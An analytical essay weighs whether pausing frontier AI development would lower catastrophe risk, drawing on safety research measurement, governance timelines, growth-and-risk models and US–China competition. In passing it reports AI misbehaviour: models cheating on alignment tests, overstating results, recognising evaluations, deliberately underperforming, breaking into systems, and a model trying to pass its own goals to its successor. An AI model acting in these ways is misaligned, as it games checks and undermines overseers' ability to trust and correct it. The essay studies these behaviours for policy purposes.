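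In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples, missing from the public version, that made the company's monitoring look weaker.

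METR's review means that today's low risk can't count as evidence that safety research is highly productive. It doesn't show that the research is unproductive either, since alignment training may have helped even if limited capability was the main protection. Developers are working to remove that protection by making models more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

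Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, shows that some kinds of safety work progress much faster than others. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, while the team was having more success translating models' internal activity into text. Tools that do this are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic uses, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

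Years of work on complete explanations did not succeed, so a sceptic of a pause could argue that more years might not help. But researchers also discovered an approach that works better by studying capable models. An 18-month horizon leaves little room for a five-year project. If governments promised a long pause, the team might reasonably restart some of those projects. A series of six-week delays would not have the same effect, even if they added up to a year, because nobody could plan for it.

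### Can AI systems do the alignment research?

Four Signals' *Anthropic's Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026) summarises the most encouraging result, a test in which Claude fixed all ten alignment failures but tried to cheat 2.4 percent of the time. If AI systems can do such repairs reliably, a company could run thousands of these systems at once, and a few months of delay would allow far more safety research than a few months did in 2023.

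However, fixing a known failure is easier than finding one that nobody suspects. Also, if the same rate of attempted cheating applied independently to each of 30 results in a safety argument, there would be about an even chance of at least one attempt. People could check all 30, but that would take time, and Anthropic's employees already struggle to read what their agents produce.

Some models overstated their results in Epoch AI's test, which raises a related worry about alignment research. Others can check a claim about a new training method by training a model with it and measuring how well it performs. No comparable test exists for a claim that a future superintelligence will be safe, so overstatement there is harder to catch.

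These studies provide some evidence that a pause would produce a lot of safety research, but much less evidence about how far that research would lower the risk. They also don't show whether AI will speed up safety research more than capability research. If it speeds up both equally, researchers may finish the same amount of safety work before each new model as they do now, because new models will also arrive sooner. A pause would then help by letting safety research continue at the faster rate while capability research stopped.

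### What would it take to measure safety productivity?

Nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety work removes. Gan's value for safety productivity, 8.3 percent a month, is fitted rather than measured. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Those numbers could show how much effort goes into safety, but not how much that effort reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

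Researchers would first have to separate safer training from changes in capability. They could take a single pretrained model, train some copies with last year's alignment methods and others with this year's, and compare how often each kind causes serious harm in realistic tests. If the hazard falls from h₀ to h₁ as a result of m months of research, then safety productivity is

σ = 1 − (h₁/h₀)^(1/m)

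Suppose older methods lead to 40 serious failures in 10,000 runs, and methods developed over the next 12 months reduce this to 20. If hazard is proportional to the failure rate, then σ, the rate at which hazard falls, is about 5.6 percent a month. But if a third of the apparent improvement came from models recognising the test, the true count would be about 27 failures and σ would be 3.3 percent.

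The tests would therefore have to look the same to the model as real work, and researchers would need a large number of them. Claude Mythos 5 failed in 9 of 43 runs of AISI's exercise, so its true failure rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 percent. Researchers would need about 185 runs of each of two models to have a good chance of detecting that one fails half as often as the other. To be 95 percent confident that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 runs, they would need about 30,000 runs without seeing it.

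Researchers would also have to test whether the methods transfer by applying them unchanged to a more capable model and checking how much of the benefit remains. To learn what a pause adds, they would need to record how many people and AI systems did the research, how much compute the work used and how long it took. Otherwise they could not tell whether the improvement came from calendar time or from extra effort, which a company could provide without a pause.

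The hardest step is estimating the chance of a catastrophe from failures in tests. No AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers can't check whether halving the number of unsanctioned actions in a hacking exercise halves the danger. It might remove almost all of the danger or almost none, depending on whether the remaining failures are the ones that could lead to a catastrophe. Any estimate must rely partly on expert judgement about how small failures lead to large ones. Forecasters could at least state those judgements in advance and check them against the next generation of models.

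Even small gains could justify waiting. Carlsmith estimates that an ideal pause is worth continuing if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, depending on how one counts the downsides of delay. For someone who puts the total risk at 20 percent, research would need to lower the later hazard by only about 0.5 percent a month to cut that risk by one percentage point over a year. Current tests could not reliably distinguish an effect that small from no effect.

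## Can laws, auditors and treaties catch up during a pause?

Better safety methods reduce risk only if developers use them, and a company in a close race may skip a test that would delay its next model. Laws, audits and treaties can hold every developer to the same precautions, so that careful companies don't fall behind. Few of these exist for frontier AI. *Pacing the Frontier*, which AI company employees signed in July 2026, says the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier down. A pause could give governments time to build them, but some would take years.

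### What governments would have to build

Regulators need to know how capable the strongest models are, including unreleased models that companies use internally. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals the AI Futures Project published about a week after the staff statement, recommends combining many benchmarks into a single index and keeping some of them private so that companies can't train for them. A company might also make its model underperform on purpose. Auditors could look for this by training the model further on AI research tasks and reviewing how the company had trained it. Once development resumed, good measurements could reveal a dangerous model before the company used it.

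Outside auditors would need access to a company's internal systems to check whether its safeguards work. METR has had such access at Anthropic, but Anthropic grants it voluntarily. In the comments on the AI Futures Project proposals, one reader warned that a company could cooperate while the findings caused it little trouble, then restrict access once an audit might delay training. Another pointed out that bank examiners have a legal right of access and can arrive unannounced.

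Companies also have to fix the faults that auditors find. Suppose, using invented figures, that auditors found 60 percent of the faults that could cause a catastrophe and companies fixed half of those. The hazard from such faults would fall by 30 percent. If a regulator could block a model until the company fixed it, the reduction could approach 60 percent with the same auditing. Voluntary audits may therefore achieve much less than compulsory ones.

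Companies and countries also need a way to verify how their rivals use compute. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, described several methods. Meters in a data centre could record power use, which gives clues about the kind of work its chips are doing. Secure features in the chips could confirm how their owner uses them. Inspectors could rerun a small sample of the computations and compare the results. A trusted AI could also examine confidential records, report only whether the owner had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

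None of these methods is mature, and IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on them. If verification were reliable, states could keep limits on the most dangerous research after a pause while companies resumed other work. Otherwise, states would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centres.

Security against theft matters because no regulator can supervise a stolen model. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out government hackers, so if the companies raced to superhuman AI, China might obtain the same capabilities almost immediately. If the companies slowed down and improved their security first, their lead over China might even be larger when they reached it.

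International agreements would reduce the fear that a careful country will fall behind a careless one. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted alone, China would take about a year to catch up, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. A pause by the United States alone therefore provides about a year, while an international one could last for decades. But an international pause takes longer to arrange, since both sides have to accept the same auditors and look for data centres the other may have hidden.

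### What followed the 2023 letter

"Pause Giant AI Experiments," the 2023 open letter, called for a six-month pause to allow work of this kind. No leading lab paused, so the months from March to September 2023 show how much governments and companies built when AI risk was suddenly in the news, but not what a pause would have produced.

In May 2023, President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. In July, leading companies promised to let independent experts test models before release and to protect unreleased weights, among other commitments listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Fifteen companies made such commitments that year, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Britain set up a taskforce that in November became the AI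 Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI).

When the six months ended, the United States still had no regulator for frontier AI, no compulsory audits, no system for tracking large pools of compute and no new liability law. At the end of October, President Biden issued an executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which required developers to report their largest training runs and their safety test results. Federal agencies finished every task due within 270 days on schedule, so the government could work quickly when it had clear instructions. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Institutions built during a pause will not reduce later risk if the next government abolishes them.

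### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised outside checks. Five of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, had already promised outside checks in their 2023 commitments. The sixth was SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers in the accord. Companies monitor their models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees all three.

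The accord had no dates until early December. Each company then agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

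Hiring an auditor within three months of signing the accord is fast, but the auditor may be hired a month before the standards it is supposed to check are ready, and it has no deadline for finishing. The commitments remain voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

Other American measures have the same weakness. In June, Trump gave security agencies a 30-day window to examine powerful models before release, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that companies could decline the review and the government could not block a release. In October, his AI task force gave itself 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a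 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

### How long binding rules take

The European Union has gone furthest towards binding rules. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the final law appeared in July 2024. It will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The main rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

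The postponement has little bearing on frontier models, because the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini in a separate chapter. Even so, that chapter began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the Act was first proposed.

Britain is trying to reach an international agreement faster. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads it in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people can notice when an AI goes wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and the public is confident that AI does good. None of these limits how fast companies may advance. AISI will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

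*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Burnham's plan in September 2026, but the leaders' summit isn't until November 2027. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Krasodomski (2026) warns in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law.

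The table compares these schedules with those of the three earlier halts, in DNA research, virology and nuclear testing.

| Institution | Counted from | Ready, or due | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord: external auditors hired | Signing, September 2026 | December 2026 | 3 |
| Voluntary commitments by AI companies | Open letter, March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 |
| White House accord: minimum internal standards | Signing, September 2026 | January 2027 | 4 |
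| US executive order on AI | Open letter, March 2023 | October 2023 | 7 |
| Manchester Compact | Public plan, September 2026 | November 2027 | 14 |
| US rules for recombinant DNA | Scientists' call for a halt, July 1974 | June 1976 | 23 |
| US review of gain-of-function research | Funding pause, October 2014 | December 2017 | 38 |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI models | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2025 | 52 |
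| Partial nuclear test ban | Moratorium, November 1958 | August 1963 | 57 |
| EU rules for high-risk uses of AI | Proposal, April 2021 | December 2027 | 80 |

Companies and presidents can make promises or issue orders within about seven months, but detailed rules and treaties have taken two to seven years. A six-month pause is therefore long enough for another accord but not for a law like the AI Act. Anthropic's six-week delay is too short for either.

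However, the work doesn't have to fit entirely inside the pause. It only has to finish before dangerous systems arrive. Suppose they would arrive in A months without a pause, an institution takes B months to build, the pause lasts T months, and developers later win back a share c of the delay. The institution is ready in time if

B ≤ A + (1 − c)T

Suppose dangerous systems are 15 months away and an institution needs 24 months to be ready. A 12-month pause is long enough if developers make up none of the lost time, because dangerous systems then arrive after 27 months. If developers make up half of it, the systems arrive after 21 months, three months before the institution is ready. A short pause can therefore be enough for an institution that is nearly ready, but a one-year pause is too short for one that needs four years if dangerous systems are only two years away.

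### Does pressure or experience build institutions?

Supporters of a pause argue that regulators can't keep up with a technology that changes while they write the rules. The European Commission, for example, drafted the AI Act before ChatGPT existed, and European governments and the Parliament had to add the chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations. A pause would let officials finish rules for the models that already exist. Companies could also become more cooperative if they knew they could resume development only once audits were in place.

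The halts in recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research support this argument, because both led to government rules and researchers could not carry on as before while officials talked.

Sceptics reply that institutions act only when they face concrete systems and incidents, so months without either are wasted. Much of what happened in 2026 fits this view. The accord's language on models that break into other systems followed a series of such cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the American task force first acted after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. Burnham called for international rules just after a cyberattack, which he believed AI had assisted, forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline.

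Sceptics can also point to the delay of the EU's AI Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the 2026 changes to the Act were mostly cosmetic and only gave officials more time. Raposo objects to the Act as overregulation and is not writing about a pause on AI development, but the criticism applies to any deadline that officials extend without deciding how to use the extra time.

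The nuclear testing moratorium gives some support to each side. Almost three years of talks on a complete test ban failed, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. The narrower treaty of 1963 came ten months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war, and it left out underground tests because they were hardest to detect from abroad. But during the moratorium, in 1959, the American government started Project Vela to develop ways of detecting nuclear explosions from a distance, and it launched the first Vela satellites a week after the treaty took effect. IFP recommends a similar programme for AI.

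Incidents do seem to decide when governments act, but governments could still learn from them during a pause, because companies would keep running today's models, which already cause incidents. Auditors could practise on those models. Relying on incidents is also dangerous when a single failure could be irreversible. IFP adds that governments under pressure after a disaster may choose bad policies, such as broad bans on new data centres.

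Officials sometimes notice a gap in the law before something goes wrong. IFP notes that neither California's nor New York's law on frontier AI would have required OpenAI to disclose the break-in at Hugging Face. In June 2026, a month before the break-in, members of Congress had introduced a bill that would require reports on AI models used only inside companies, but they had not had time to close the gap.

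### Building the machinery in advance

Governments can prepare before a pause begins. IFP proposes a conditional form of pacing, in which experts decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be too dangerous and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute from that research to safety work, protection against attacks, or wider use of existing AI. IFP does not think the current level of automation justifies this. Even with such pacing, AI might improve much faster than it does today.

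The American government would first need more people who can judge whether a company has crossed a threshold. IFP wants Congress to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main office for testing AI models, and has recommended a staff of 184. CAISI would write the thresholds, place its staff inside companies and help lead a consortium to develop verification technology.

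People who disagree about how near the danger is could still agree to a threshold, since those who doubt that AI will ever reach it would expect to lose nothing. But the government has to notice when AI crosses the threshold and respond before it goes much further. IFP estimates that AI's hacking capabilities double about every five months. Companies needed three months to hire auditors under the accord. If a government needed four, those capabilities would grow by a factor of about 1.7 in that time.

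The AI Futures Project would therefore test rules and auditing arrangements before anyone needs them. Its members disagree about whether a drastic slowdown today would help, but all of them support a moderate one now, to gain experience. They would start by having companies devote 5 to 20 percent of their compute to safety research and publish the results. Publication is meant to discourage companies from using this compute to improve their products, because competitors would share the benefit. But if companies had to publish all of their code, they might keep their real methods out of the experiments, which would make the research less useful. Finding the right publication rule will probably take several attempts. The government could also choose auditors and decide what they may see before giving them anything to enforce.

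IFP also suggests practising verification through a contest in which teams receive small clusters of chips and sign mock agreements about how they will use them. The organisers would pay prizes both for cheating without getting caught and for proving that another team had cheated.

Trials like these answer much of the sceptics' objection because they give officials real systems and failures to learn from before a disaster happens, but they do not give anyone legal authority. The AI Futures Project believes the American government could order a pause today with almost no preparation. A reader objected that no existing law clearly allows this, and that a new one would take four to six years to become enforceable, counting the time needed to get it through Congress, set up an agency, consult the public and resolve lawsuits. Others replied that presidents act without clear authority and that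 Congress has passed emergency laws within days.

The estimate of four to six years is one reader's guess, but even four years from August 2026 would put an enforceable rule in 2030. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for what they call the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and they are confident that aggressive pacing should begin by then. If the Automated Coder would otherwise arrive in mid-2028, a one-year pause would delay it to mid-2029. On the four-year estimate, a law that Congress started to write in 2026 would still not be enforceable by then.

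Congress can move much faster after a scandal. It passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the auditing of public companies, about eight months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. But the board that oversees auditors under the Act didn't begin work until 2003. One reader of the AI Futures Project's proposals concluded that lawmakers should draft an AI bill now, so that it is ready when the next incident creates the will to pass it.

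## What dangers continue or grow while development is stopped?

A pause gives safety researchers and regulators time they need, but it can also add risk. AI models already in use stay in use, risks that do not come from AI continue, and developers who ignore the pause can overtake those who observe it.

### Existing models stay in use

A pause on development leaves existing models in use, so state risk continues. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a company that catches a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor. Slowing down would probably help, but the company would mainly need to take the model out of use until good safeguards were in place.

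A pause could lead people to use existing models more. The simplest pause that the AI Futures Project proposes would have companies use all their compute to serve customers. A company that now uses 40 percent of its compute this way, roughly Anthropic's share in 2025, would run 2.5 times as much AI for customers immediately, and 7.5 times as much after a year if its stock of chips tripled. Engineers would also keep finding cheaper ways to run the models. In Gan's model, the hazard depends on how capable AI is and how much researchers know about safety, not on how many copies are running, but more use probably increases the danger from misuse and accidents.

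This risk may be small for now, judging by METR's review of Anthropic's July models. If a pause began later, the models left in use would be more capable, and the monthly risk could be much higher.

Catch-up after a pause reduces state risk, and Gan's scenario allows a rough estimate of how much. In it, takeoff lasts 18 months and compute doubles every six months. Suppose quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. A 12-month pause at the start would then delay the end of takeoff from month 18 to about month 23, rather than month 30, because developers would resume with four times as much compute. The world would spend 12 more months with the weakest model and about seven fewer with stronger ones. If the stronger models were on average more than 1.8 times as dangerous per month, the pause would lower the state risk of the takeoff period even if nobody learned anything from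 it. This calculation leaves out any extra danger from taking the same steps faster.

### Risks from outside AI

Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural disasters pose little risk to humanity over a few years. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the chance of such disasters ending humanity is less than 1 in 870,000 in any given year. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases are more serious. The paper uses an illustrative figure of 0.1 percent a year for all human-made existential risks at today's level of technology.

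*The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's higher estimate of a one in six chance of catastrophe over the coming century. That averages about 0.18 percent a year, but it includes the risk from AI.

Some of these dangers could grow during an AI pause because other technologies would keep advancing. Leigh describes how researchers assembled horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments they had ordered, for about $100,000 in roughly six months. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, an essay on technological risk, argues more generally that society keeps changing even when a technology is frozen. Its example is the movement against nuclear power, which led to more coal burning because demand for electricity kept rising.

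A pause could also hold back some biological danger. Leigh cites researchers who argue that language models spread specialist knowledge and that AI design tools make it easier to engineer a pathogen. But better AI could also help scientists detect outbreaks and develop vaccines, so it is unclear whether a pause would raise or lower the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic.

#### Why faster development might be safer

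Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the most systematic case that slowing technology can increase the danger. They study existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. If h(A) is the hazard at that level and v(A) is the speed at which the world moves through it, the cumulative hazard is

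H = ∫ h(A)/v(A) dA

The risk from each stage of technological progress is the risk per year at that stage multiplied by the number of years the world spends there. Moving through a dangerous stage twice as fast therefore halves the risk it adds, even if the yearly risk rises in the short run because more dangerous technologies arrive sooner.

Stopping forever is the worst choice in this model, because a catastrophe is eventually certain if the hazard stays above zero and never falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to the technology of 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower at first, but humanity would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end in disaster.

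The simple model gives no reason to expect that more advanced technology will ever be safe. If the hazard never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a government that can give up some consumption for safety. If x is the share of possible consumption that people keep, the hazard is

h = c × A^α × x^β

where c is a constant. Technology raises the hazard, and sacrifices lower it. They assume that β is larger than α, so a society that held its consumption constant and spent all further growth on safety would become safer. In their numerical example α is 1 and β is 2, so such a society would halve the hazard each time its technology level doubled.

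Poor societies give up little for safety because they need the consumption. As people grow richer, an extra purchase matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, as pollution often does when countries develop, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth brings the safer period sooner, and the prospect of a richer future also gives the government a reason to be more careful now.

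A short pause has a small effect. In the numerical example, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of long-term survival, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, halting all technology for a year would lower it by about 0.07 points. Even if advanced AI would have removed every other danger as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would add only that year's hazard of 0.1 percent. A one-year pause would therefore need to lower the risk from AI by only about 0.1 percentage points to offset this. A 30-year halt would add about 3 percent to the cumulative hazard, which is much more serious.

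Wealth also reduces the hazard very slowly in this example. The hazard starts to fall around 2050 and eventually declines by only 0.4 percent a year. At that rate it takes more than 170 years to halve, so a delay of one or two years makes little difference.

#### When the result fails

The result changes if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, which corresponds to step risk. They assume the hazard per month is proportional to speed^ζ, so the total hazard of a given advance is proportional to speed^(ζ−1). The table shows how an advance's total hazard depends on its speed if society takes the same precautions at any speed.

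| How the monthly hazard depends on speed | Half the usual speed | Twice the usual speed | Seven times the usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (ζ = 0) | Doubles | Halves | Falls to a seventh |
| In proportion to speed (ζ = 1) | No change | No change | No change |
| With the square of speed (ζ = 2) | Halves | Doubles | Rises sevenfold |

In the middle row, each step of progress carries the same risk at any speed, so only stopping before the last step improves the chance of getting through safely. The bottom row describes what critics fear from a surge after a pause. If developers recovered half the progress lost in a 12-month pause within a single month, that stretch of progress would be seven times as dangerous as usual.

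If society responds to faster development by taking more precautions, speeding up may lower the total hazard even when ζ is somewhat above one. But this relies partly on precautions that cover several experiments at once, such as testing wastewater for new diseases. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that this assumption does not hold for safety equipment that every laboratory needs. Testing a new AI model seems closer to the laboratory case, because each model needs its own tests.

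Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) consider both kinds of risk together in the paper's later version, published in December 2025 and revised again in January 2026. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate can be finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments. Above that rate, slowing down makes the world safer. 2PM, a business commentary, nevertheless concludes that slowing progress usually raises the chance of disaster and that risk "is outrun". The model doesn't support such a general conclusion about AI, because it doesn't show whether frontier AI is advancing faster or slower than the safest rate.

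The result also assumes that every technology speeds up or slows down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on their own schedule, whatever happens to technology. The hazard after t years is

h = A/(1 + t)², with A = (1 + t)^k

If k is 0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If technology stands still (k = 0), the chance of survival rises to 37 percent. If k is 1.5, technology outpaces safety and catastrophe is certain. Supporters of an AI pause similarly think that faster AI development would leave too little time for alignment research and legislation. A pause would also slow one group of technologies while vaccine research and other protective work continued.

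Poor policy is another reason the result may fail. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's stronger results assume that governments weigh safety against consumption sensibly, and they cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that governments fall far short of this. Leigh explains that this happens because future generations can't pay for their own protection, each country hopes that others will bear the cost, and companies earn more from new capabilities than from safeguards. If extra wealth does not lead to extra safety, faster growth may only bring dangerous technologies sooner.

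In some versions of the model, catastrophe is certain at any speed of development because people never come to value safety enough. Stopping at a fairly safe level of technology could then let civilisation last much longer, though not forever.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner favour regulating dangerous technologies with measures that target particular risks without slowing progress in general very much. In their model, regulation is one of the main ways growth makes the world safer. A short pause on frontier AI could meet that standard for regulation, but a halt of several decades would be harder to defend.

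### If only some developers stop

If only some developers stop, their rivals gain on them. Whether this makes a catastrophe more likely depends on how careful the rivals are. Suppose the leading developer has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe without a pause and a 15 percent chance after one, and a less careful rival that overtook it would have a 30 percent chance. The pause then lowers the total risk only if the rival has less than a one in three chance of overtaking. If the rival is as careful as the leader, a change of leader does not make a catastrophe more likely, though it could still affect who holds power afterwards.

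#### How far behind is China?

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months in AI capabilities. It estimates that China would need longer, about a year, to catch up if American development halted, because Chinese companies could no longer draw on new American models and methods, for example through distillation (training a model on the outputs of another). Together, the estimates imply that Chinese companies would then advance at only a third to two thirds of their present speed.

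The best published American models appear to have only a small performance lead over the best Chinese ones. *US vs China*, an anonymous website that relies on other people's data, cites Stanford's AI Index 2026 for a gap of 2.7 percentage points. In early 2023 the gap was between 17.5 and 31.6 points. This comparison leaves out models that companies keep for internal use, so it may understate the American lead.

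The gap in chips is much larger. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China, but it has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to a November 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The record for the largest data centre has recently doubled every seven months. If the Horinger site grew at that rate and Colossus 2 stopped growing, Horinger would take a little over two years to catch up.

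Huawei is short of both fast memory and efficient chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory to grow from almost threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives an advantage in total computing power of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028.

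China could close much of the gap by buying chips instead of making them. If the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so these chips would equal about 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They would also be easier to use than Chinese chips, whose software Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

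This evidence makes it plausible that China would need a year or more to catch up. Chinese models are close to American ones despite a large shortage of chips, which suggests that China benefits greatly from American discoveries. But Chinese companies may also have become better at getting results from few chips. If so, they would depend less on American work and could catch up sooner.

#### Work that moves abroad or underground

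Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would push some AI development into countries with weaker rules or into secret projects that no auditor could inspect. The people who obeyed the pause would tend to be the more careful ones. Even an international agreement would leave this problem, because governments may not find every data centre.

Large secret projects need many chips, which are hard to hide, but methods leak more easily. Davidson, writing for Forethought, suggests that companies could defend against this by improving their security, favouring methods that help only with very large amounts of compute, and designing their best software to run badly on any chips but their own. All three defences would take preparation, and the first two would also help against foreign spies.

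#### A shared pause can narrow the lead

Davidson worries about the balance of power even if the United States and China both observe a pause. Under the *AI 2040* plan, companies in all countries would publish their methods, and China would be allowed to build many more chips. The American share of the world's AI compute would fall from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent by 2040, while China's would rise from 8 percent to 20 percent. This would reduce the American advantage from tenfold to less than twofold.

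The AI Futures Project's rule is that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that rule, an explosion using all American chips would be about five times as fast as one using all Chinese chips if it began before the deal, but only about 1.5 times as fast if it began in 2040. If the deal collapsed then, neither country could slow down for safety without a serious risk of losing the race.

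The plan's penalty, destroying both countries' data centres, would restore much of the American advantage in compute, because each country would keep chips in storage in roughly the old proportions. But China would still have the published methods and probably the latest chip technology. Davidson fears a Chinese victory would lead to a single global dictator. He still thinks the plan lowers the risk of an AI takeover much more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance, and he wants a version that better preserves the present balance.

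#### Could a pause protect the lead?

The AI Futures Project argues that an American pause would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal. China would still gain ground, but more slowly than America's current lead of a few months suggests.

A lead is also worth little if a rival can steal the resulting model. Suppose that the United States is six months ahead, but that Chinese spies would steal the first superhuman model within a month of its completion. The real lead would then be one month. If American companies paused for six months and used the time to secure their systems, China might advance at half its usual speed and close the gap by three months. That would leave a lead of three months instead of one, but only if the companies could secure their systems before the theft.

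The American government could also end the pause if China came too close. It would have the chips to accelerate quickly, but doing so could cause the hurried surge that critics of a pause fear. Governments would also have to notice China's progress in time, which is difficult if the best Chinese models are secret. A government willing to use up a limited lead would still have to decide when to do so.

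China might instead slow down too, since its government has its own reasons to avoid losing control of AI. The AI Futures Project thinks this could lead to an informal international pause and eventually a formal agreement. It also thinks experience with rules at home would help the United States negotiate that agreement. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing also began before there was a treaty. China reacted with hostility to Amodei's proposal, but it may respond differently to an American pause that has already begun.

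## How much catastrophe risk does a month of delay remove?

Without measurements of what safety research achieves, any estimate of how much risk a month of delay removes has to start from someone's judgement. Gan's model can turn one such judgement into estimates for other pause lengths and assumptions.

### Direct guesses

In an example published in August 2026, the AI Futures Project imagines that outside assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent if companies go through the takeoff period at full speed, which takes 18 months. They put it at about 40 percent under a regime that limits how much risk each company may run, with the United States still ahead of China. The project says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and offers these numbers only as an illustration.

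The example doesn't say how long the delay would be, but it is probably about a year at most, since the project thinks China would need roughly that long to catch up if American development halted. The regime would also give companies reasons to use safer but less efficient algorithms, monitor their AI systems more closely and withdraw a model caught trying to pass on its own goals. If these precautions explain much of the fall from 75 to 40 percent, the extra time explains less of it.

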